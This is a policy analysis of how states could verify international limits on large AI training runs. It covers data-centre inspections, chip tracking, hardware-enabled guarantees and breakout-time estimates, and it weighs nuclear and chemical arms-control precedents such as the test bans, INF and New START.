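A state that gives up a large training run needs to know that its rivals are giving theirs up too, and to learn of any violation while it can still respond. Inspectors therefore have to check that the data centres a country has declared are doing only what the country says, and look for data centres it has not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think states could eventually do both jobs well enough to trust the results, but nobody has yet built or tested much of the equipment.

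### Inside a declared data centre

Suppose the United States and China have adopted the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. China declares a data centre in Guizhou with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples. It says it uses the chips to answer customers' questions and to do some small, permitted training.

Inspectors would first visit the building, count the chips, compare the total with China's declaration, and install security cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately because it requires permission to enter but no new technology.

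Chips could also report their own location, which would save some visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so a 4-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow this down to a general area without revealing the building. But anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place, so the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

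Neither method shows what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much higher enrichment than a power station. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical trace of this kind. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer people's questions.

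The data centre's operator therefore has to record which job each chip worked on and for how long, and inspectors check whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. In a year, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 of them, or 0.8%, so the operator has to account for more than 99.2% of the chip-hours to rule one out. The same run would take almost 10% of a single month's chip-hours, but inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across months, since a developer can pause a run and continue it later.

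An operator could falsify the records, so inspectors pick some pieces of recorded work at random, re-run them on other computers and check whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the pieces is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 0.8% of the pieces false, re-running 370 gives a chance of about 95%, so inspectors have to repeat only a tiny part of the work.

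This arithmetic holds only if re-running a false record always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list ensuring this as an unsolved problem, because an operator might design code and data to pass a partial re-run. Repeating an AI computation also doesn't always give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to tell harmless differences from signs of a false record.

Re-running work also requires computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Chinese companies will not want to send their models to an American data centre, and American officials will not want to rely on results from a Chinese one.

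Inspectors can also compare the accounts with physical measurements. If the building used much more electricity than the recorded jobs should have taken, the operator would need to explain the difference. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reveal what chips were doing if a determined state tried to hide it. Inspectors would do better with temporary access to the code, which would show them what each kind of work normally looks like.

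Auditors would also have to keep returning to recount chips, check their equipment and talk to staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that some could work full time inside AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors in this way at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

A data centre that only runs finished models could avoid much of this. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips, but only a very slow connection between each group and the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently join one large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to see any code.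 Scher and Thiergart think this would probably take only minor changes to existing technology.

The restriction would prevent the Guizhou operator from doing any permitted training that needed more than one group. The operator could still use the chips to run models that do AI research. To detect that, inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, which is much more sensitive information than the layout of the cables.

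### Checking work without reading it

A data centre's records can contain a company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a government's. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes protecting them with "verifiable confidential computing". Confidential computing runs a program where outsiders cannot read its data. It is verifiable if both governments can confirm that the protection works and that the right program is running.

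One way to check compliance is to use security features inside the AI chips. Both sides approve a program, which the chip runs in a protected area, and the chip releases only the result. For example, an American inspector could learn how a Chinese model scored on a safety test without getting a copy of the model. Some Nvidia chips already have features of this kind. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but think existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. China would also have to trust chips designed by an American company.

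Another way to check compliance is to leave the AI chips unchanged and use separate equipment that both governments have examined. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with specialised verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can analyse private information without revealing it. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips so that trusted computers could compare it with the declared work. Operators could add some versions to their existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

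Ammann, a technical specialist at a British government research agency, has helped design a device that could also stop forbidden work. The design, called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would check instructions to and from the chip and block any that broke the rules, such as one to continue a training run past the agreed size. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable the chip. An agreed number of governments would have to approve any change to the rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

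A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof also lets a company prove a statement about a model, such as that it met an agreed safety standard, without revealing anything else about it. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse concede that such proofs still take far too much computing power for most uses in AI.

### The search for undeclared sites

Even if inspectors check Guizhou thoroughly, they may learn nothing about a data centre that China has kept secret. Scher considers this the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research.

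Scher and Thiergart would mainly look for missing chips rather than hidden buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a secret project may not need a single large data centre. But if inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they could add up the chips a country had made or bought, subtract those it had declared or scrapped, and look for the rest.

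Small errors in this sum could leave many chips unaccounted for. If a country has a million advanced chips and the register is wrong by 1%, 10,000 could be missing, as many as in the Guizhou data centre. Chips sold before the tracking began are especially hard to account for, because inspectors have to rely on old sales records and what the owners tell them. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking existing chips early.

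States can also use "national technical means", their own ways of observing each other from outside. Satellites can photograph a building site and its power lines. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, look for unusual hiring or payments for chips, and recruit informants. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show in broad terms how a country is investing in computing and power, but not reliably what it is computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

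Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than earlier secret weapons programmes. Only chips and data centres leave a noticeable physical footprint, and research can use very few chips. In a study Scher cites, Barnett found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

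Methods that work in a small experiment often fail in a larger one, so researchers in a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test theirs. If they use a declared data centre, inspectors can review the training code for unpublished methods. Finding one might expose the laboratory. This would not help if the researchers also had a large secret data centre.

The people involved in a secret data centre may be easier to find than its chips. Somebody has to build it, supply its electricity and keep it running, and any of these people could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar programme for AI, with anonymity and perhaps asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers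 and officials. Polygraph tests might help inspectors decide where to investigate further, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

These methods are the ones governments can use soonest, but they become weaker if AI systems take over the research. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but might later need only computing power. Fewer people would then know about the project, so fewer could report it.

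### Ready now, or after years of work

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, group the main methods into six layers.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip computes | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips for private analysis | Unsolved technical and security problems |
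| Analog sensors | Compare measurements such as power use with declared work | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Search for violations with or without cooperation | Outsiders may be unable to confirm the findings |

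Each layer could verify an agreement on its own if it worked fully, and several together should catch more violations. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation and that their failures are unrelated. Three layers would all miss it 2.7% of the time, and all six less than 0.1%. But the failures may well be related. A project with loyal staff might defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants together, and a breakthrough in hardware tampering might defeat several technical layers.

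The four main studies differ in how soon they expect the checks to work.

| Study | Usable now | Needs development | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | On-site inspections, chip counts, cameras | Trusted data centres, flexHEGs, secure location checks | Under two years for one flexHEG design, years for most methods |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network taps, sensors and ways to analyse their data | "Eventually", after significant progress |
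| Harack and colleagues | Checks on some agreements to share knowledge or resources | Private checks on data-centre computations | A few years, or five in their summary table, with serious effort |
| Scher | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence, signed statements from staff | Most checks on what chips are doing | No estimate |

Harack and colleagues say governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they had to do so very soon. The two teams disagree mainly because they expect inspectors to have different levels of access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and think that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues want methods that would work even for secret military uses of AI, so their inspectors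 need better technology.

Harack and colleagues also assume that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve. These pessimistic assumptions make their forecast more convincing, but it still depends on people building and testing new equipment. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years.

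Those five years would start when governments began a serious effort. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still asking the United States to develop verification technology faster. If that effort began at the end of 2026, the checks would be ready around the end of 2031. By then, better algorithms would probably have shrunk the training runs that inspectors had to look for.

### Five tests for a verification regime

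A good detection method may still give too little warning. Emery-Xu and colleagues would judge any proposed regime by five things:

- how long other states would take to discover a violation
- how long the violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, its breakout time
- whether other states could stop the violator in the time that remained
- where each major power would stand if the regime collapsed
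- how states could get from the present situation to the proposed regime

Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit a country based on its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough material for a bomb. They can estimate this from the country's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI has no comparably mature science, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody can predict well what a given training run will produce.

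Breakout time includes the length of the training run, which can be calculated. Suppose a violator has *N* undeclared chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and it gets 40% of that speed in practice. A run of *C* FLOP then takes *C* ÷ (*N* × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

| Undeclared chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
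|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Suppose other states have a 20% chance each month of discovering a 10²⁵ FLOP run. They have about an 88% chance of discovering it before it finishes if it uses 1,000 chips, but only a 19% chance if it uses 10,000. An annual inspection could easily miss either run.

The calculation leaves out several factors that could lengthen the real breakout time. The violator must first obtain the chips and build a site, which gives other states more time to notice. Chips break down, and some training runs fail. Training across several sites may be less efficient than the calculation assumes. After the run, the violator still has to test and deploy the model.

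Other omitted factors could shorten breakout. The violator might steal an advanced model, or improve one it already has, instead of training a new one. Better algorithms, or letting a finished model reason for longer, could also make up for a smaller training run. It is also unknown whether a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would give its owner a decisive advantage, particularly since companies have already trained models with more compute than that.

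Simple rules can shorten detection time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect inspectors to discover violations later under rules meant to separate good uses of computing power from bad ones than under rules that forbid all use above an easily measured level. If the treaty banned data centres as large as the one in Guizhou, inspectors could report a violation as soon as they found the building. But the ban would also stop much harmless work.

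Once other states discover a violation, they still need time to respond. If they discover the 290-day run after 120 days, they have 170 days left to demand an inspection, cut off supplies or threaten trade penalties. If they discover the 29-day run after three weeks, they have about eight days, which is too short for most sanctions to work. Emery-Xu and colleagues say states must be confident that they could disrupt a violation, if necessary by conventional military means. An American attack on a data centre in Guizhou, or a Chinese attack on one in Virginia, would risk war between nuclear powers, so the threat might not be believable.

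FlexHEGs would partly avoid this difficulty, because they could block a forbidden run before it finished. But this would work only on chips that had the device, and a secret project would look for chips without it. FlexHEGs would also let whoever controlled the rules switch off another country's computing. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement through verification equipment.

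The same concern applies to what would happen if the regime collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to reject arrangements that would leave them with less computing power than before, or with data centres in places a rival could easily attack. Neither China nor the United States would want to depend on a permission system that the other could shut down. Each country would also keep what it had learned during inspections about the other's most important data centres, and could use it to choose targets.

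Governments could introduce the full regime in stages, counting chips and protecting whistleblowers while engineers test taps, sensors and flexHEGs. Daley suggests that the two countries begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the test-ban treaty later used its work, but AI is changing too quickly for that much preparation. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

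Checking compliance may be easier early on, while private companies still do most AI research. Governments can ask an outside organisation to monitor the companies, and a rival may believe that organisation's findings more readily than a government's own assurances. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to become more involved, and it is harder to send monitors into a military laboratory. They also expect limits to be easiest to introduce before one country gains a large lead, because the leader would have more to give up.

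The available checks work best for the early stages and for finding large violations in declared data centres. They are least effective against 10,000 hidden chips, because other states might have only a few days to respond even if they discovered the chips.

### The cost of being watched

More access usually lets inspectors reach firmer conclusions, but it also exposes more secrets. Records that show whether the Guizhou data centre stayed within the cap could also show how quickly China can gather computing power and where it runs short. They could reveal which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its training.

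The access that reassures one country can also show it where the other is vulnerable. Daley takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. The problem is especially bad where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large and fixed, and its purpose is obvious, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre is nearly as visible as a silo, but its chips, like a fermenter, have many uses.

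Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. If China fears spying, it will give inspectors less information. The United States will then be less certain that China is complying, and American opponents of the agreement will demand stricter checks. China will see those checks as more chances to spy and resist them. Better technology may not end the dispute, because China must still consider what American analysts could learn from the records used to check compliance.

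AI makes it harder to judge what a disclosed record could reveal. A series of harmless-looking totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an AI system compares them with power use, job advertisements and satellite images. Inspectors may also keep data that a more capable system can interpret years later. China would have to decide whether to hand over a record today without knowing what the United States could learn from it in 2031.

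Daley's argument is plausible, but applies to some checks more than others. Counting chips reveals less than reading training code, and checking that connections between groups of chips are slow reveals little about the models running on them. Governments could improve these checks without exposing many new secrets. The argument is strongest for detailed records of computations, which inspectors need to verify a cap on training runs in a busy data centre.

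Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The equipment should reveal whether the inspected country is complying and nothing else, and that country should be able to check what information inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Confidential computing has much the same aim. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody knows whether this would work across a whole regime against a hostile state trying to get around it.

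Trusting the equipment is difficult too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to publish the full design of flexHEGs so that every country can examine it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that publication would also help anyone trying to tamper with the device. A published design can still be secure if it relies on secret keys rather than secret plans, but engineers would still have to protect those keys from a government that physically has the chip.

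### How much certainty is enough?

No set of checks will catch every violation. Technical experts can estimate how often a method will miss one, but political leaders have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that neither number came from science alone.

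Opponents of an agreement can exploit this by describing an unlikely way to cheat and insisting that the agreement is worthless until inspectors can rule it out. Some of these objections will expose real faults. To tell which ones do, Daley wants experts to agree in advance on what kinds of cheating to test for, repeat each other's tests and publish how uncertain the results are. A panel that both governments trusted could examine the sensitive cases in private, so that nobody learned how to cheat from the tests.

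In the newsletter article *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons, likewise argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that governments cannot ignore the worst cases when a technology could do enormous harm, and that fear of a surprise attack never disappeared from American nuclear planning. But they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI. They want technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

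One good reason to reject a worst-case standard is that having no agreement is also risky. Without one, the United States would have no inspectors in Guizhou and China would have no duty to stay below a cap. Checks that find most large violations could leave both countries safer than they would be with no agreement. But this argument is weaker if a single missed violation could give the cheater a lasting advantage, because the country that complied might then be worse off than if it had never signed. How strict the standard should be therefore depends partly on how decisive a lead in AI would be, which nobody knows.

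According to Panda, the IAEA's safeguards aim to detect in time when someone diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Governments could set a similar threshold for missing chips. Suppose they want a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run to take at least 90 days. At the speed per chip in the breakout example, they would need to be able to detect the loss of about 3,200 chips. In a country with a million chips, the register could be wrong by no more than 0.3%. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for an equally capable model to a third each year, keeping the 90-day minimum would require detecting a loss of about 1,100 chips after one year and about 360 after two.

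## Have major powers ever accepted limits like these?

Governments have been signing arms-control agreements since 1868, when a group of mostly European powers gave up exploding bullets. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any of these agreements is a precedent for verifiable limits on AI. They think major powers have never clearly agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology unless they had a military substitute for it.

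The claim excludes treaties that only restricted how many weapons countries deployed, and treaties on weapons that were of little use or that another weapon could replace. It also excludes treaties that do not bind major powers. Small states have given up nuclear weapons, but many of them rely on a great power for protection. A great power has no stronger state to protect it and, according to the article, has been unwilling to rely on a coalition of weaker states.

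### Biological weapons, space and missile defence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of a whole class of weapons, and the major powers signed it, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks because they gave up little. Germs can spread to the attacker's own side, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer countries.

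The signatories did not think they could verify the ban, so they included no verification measures. The Soviet Union then violated it with a huge secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Later negotiations on inspections failed over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls, as Daley recounts in War on the Rocks.

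The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It restricts deployment rather than development, and other countries can watch what goes into space. The treaty also gives states a right to inspect each other's bases on the moon, but nobody has built one. If one side broke the rule, the other could deploy weapons too, which takes less time than starting a research programme. By 1967, the superpowers had also largely lost interest in such weapons.

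The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as another limit on deploying something that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew in 2002, when missile defence had begun to look practical.

This account leaves out that Article V of the ABM Treaty also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty therefore partly limited development, and the two countries disagreed about how strict it was. At their Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

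In one clause of the treaty that may still be useful for AI, each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest similar wording to keep large data centres visible from outside.

### Harder cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues append a list of about 40 agreements and find no precedent in it. But the list omits the nuclear test treaties of 1963 and 1974, and it wrongly gives national technical means as the only form of verification for START I and New START, which both also provided for on-site inspections. The claim therefore needs checking against the agreements most likely to be counterexamples.

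| Agreement | Did it restrict development? | Did it let inspectors into the leading powers? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Yes, the size and guns of new warships | No | Partly: cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Yes, the size of nuclear tests | Yes, from 1990 | Yes: existing warheads and smaller tests |
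| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Yes, for one class of missile | Yes | Yes: other kinds of missile |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Very little | Yes | Yes: the warheads each side kept |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes: conventional and nuclear weapons |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closest to being a counterexample to the claim. Battleships were then the main measure of sea power, and the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit them. The treaty capped each navy's total battleship tonnage and barred new battleships from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 16 inches. It also required the signatories to scrap ships they were still building.

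The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the major powers' capital ships, but it had no inspectors, and Japan built cruisers heavier than it allowed. Competition also moved to other ships. The United States and Japan both turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which did much of the decisive fighting in the Pacific 20 years later. Whether carriers were a substitute is debatable, since few admirals in 1922 thought they could replace battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty is good evidence that leading powers can cap a technology they value highly, but not that they will accept inspection.

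In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and never to make or test such missiles again. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that there is no precedent for invasive monitoring of the great powers, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is one. Their narrower claim still holds, because the United States and the Soviet Union could still reach the same targets with longer-range missiles or with missiles launched from aircraft or submarines. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile.

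The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for an inspectorate. The United States, Russia and China are all members. International inspectors have watched countries destroy their chemical weapons, and they visit chemical plants, including privately owned ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention as a precedent for International Verification in their chart classifying regimes.

The ban on chemical weapons fails the test set by Emery-Xu and colleagues because these weapons are not very useful to a major power. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that nuclear weapons cause far worse suffering, yet states have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. They conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that "are not especially valuable". This supports Emery-Xu and colleagues, although it is a tendency rather than a rule.

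The National Institute for Public Policy, which opposes limits on AI, predicts that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American companies would have to obey the law. It cites German cheating under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating in nuclear arms control. Versailles is a poor comparison, because the victors of the First World War imposed it on a defeated country. The Soviet record is more relevant but mixed. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but under the INF Treaty it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. This record supports inspections at least as much as it supports avoiding treaties.

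### What happened to New START

START I and New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases, which are among the most secret places either country has. The treaties mainly limited the number of weapons. New START, for example, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. But both countries went on developing new missiles.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than half a century no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia then stopped sending the data the treaty required. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits,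 but neither could check the other's compliance as it had before.

Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* reports. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller, with more than 600 warheads compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia.

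Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania think governments are unlikely to rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three nuclear "peers" (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

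Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree, which is an advantage for AI because only two countries currently lead in it. But those two governments have recently shown little interest in limiting weapons they know how to count.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. A ban would have restricted development directly, because a country that cannot test a new warhead cannot be sure that it works. Tests in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

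The Soviet government saw such visits as an opportunity for spying. The United States at first asked for about 20 inspections a year, then gradually reduced its demand. By early 1963 it wanted seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording.

A simplified calculation shows why technical experts could not settle the number. Suppose 50 unexplained tremors occur in the Soviet Union each year, and inspectors choose at random which ones to investigate.

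| Secret tests in a year | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 6 | 32% | 62% |

Real inspectors would do better, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. But even seven inspections could easily miss a single test, while three would make a long series of tests risky. So a government that feared one secret test would want many more than seven, and one that feared only a whole programme might accept three.

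The three countries never agreed on a number, so in August 1963 they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to stop either superpower from developing new warheads. An AI agreement limited to what satellites can detect could have the same weakness, since governments might restrict new data centres without limiting what existing ones compute.

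In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This is the closest nuclear equivalent of a compute threshold for training runs, because it set a fixed limit and each country eventually agreed to let the other measure its larger tests on site. But they took 16 years to settle the verification, so the treaty came into force only in 1990, and both countries already had all the large warheads they needed. The complete ban that governments finally negotiated in 1996 has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

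### The report that rejected inspection

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The State Department asked a small group to work out how the world might control them. The group's work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who led the panel of consultants. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's leading scientist.

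The panel unanimously rejected the obvious plan, which was for every country to promise not to build bombs, run its own nuclear plants for peaceful purposes and let inspectors visit them. In its report, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the panel found "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods".

The report called the failure to take account of national rivalries the "fatal defect" of plans based on inspection, so its objection was "not merely technical". A country that makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what each plant was really for. Governments would argue endlessly about which activities were acceptable, and each would want to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed, in case its rivals were doing the same.

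The panel proposed an International Monopoly instead. One international authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, starting with the mines, and would run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at a country's intentions, because any such plant under national control would break the rules.

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them banned and destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

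The panel's reasoning applies well to AI, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. But the panel's prediction was too pessimistic. About 180 countries now have safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and few of them have tried to build a bomb. The panel was right that inspection would not be enough by itself, since many of these countries also had a powerful ally or found a bomb too expensive. Its alternative has never been tried, so the report is more useful for understanding the weaknesses of inspection than for deciding what should replace it.

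### The argument over the nuclear analogy

A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* argued that nuclear arms control can inspire AI governance but cannot serve as a template for it.

Part of the argument is that nuclear history is less encouraging than people think. American pressure stopped the weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb and did. The world has also avoided nuclear war partly by luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

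If this is right, it also weakens the case for an NPT-style regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues prefer NPT+ partly because it has the strongest historical precedent, but that precedent depended on threats, alliances and air strikes as well as a treaty.

The rest of the argument is that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept them under tight control, while private companies develop most AI and sell it to almost every industry. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) made the same distinction. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues for a similar reason that policy based on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed.

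This is a good objection to copying the IAEA, but it does not rule out inspections. Private companies also make chemicals for almost every industry, and inspectors still visit their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a chemical company can make paint or medicine without making nerve gas, and nobody has found an equally clear line between useful and dangerous AI.

Some writers still find the comparison useful. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* suggests that governments could build a stigma around dangerous AI development, as they have around nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* criticises the analogy but accepts that it draws attention to one real danger, which is that the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of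 people, much as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone.

Cold War arms control also relied on each side's ability to retaliate. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, explains that rivals who face each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but doubts that AI is stable enough for this. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a related worry that a single violation might make the violator too powerful to punish.

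A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose each side gains 3 points a year while both comply. If one side cheats, it gains 5 points that year, then the agreement collapses and both sides gain 1 point a year. Let *d*, from 0 to 1, be how much a government values a point next year compared with a point this year.

- Complying forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*).
- Cheating is worth 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

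Complying is at least as good as cheating if *d* is 0.5 or more, so governments that care enough about the future will keep the agreement. But if cheating gives a permanent lead worth 5 points every year, its value rises to 5 ÷ (1 − *d*), which is more than complying is worth, however patient the government is. The agreement can then survive only if others can stop the cheater before it gains the lead.

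Daley accepts this difference but still thinks negotiators can borrow arms control's methods for handling secrecy and doubt, without assuming that the United States and China will ever be as evenly matched as the superpowers were. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

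### Does a missing precedent show that limits are impossible?

Emery-Xu and colleagues think there is no precedent because governments examine every proposal for how it could hurt their security. But they admit that "intelligent" technology is itself unprecedented, and that new political structures might emerge to deal with it.

The historical record is too small to prove much, and a handful of failures would rule out little. If major powers had made five serious attempts to limit a technology like this, each with a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about one time in 20. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which the real ones were not, so it is only a rough guide.

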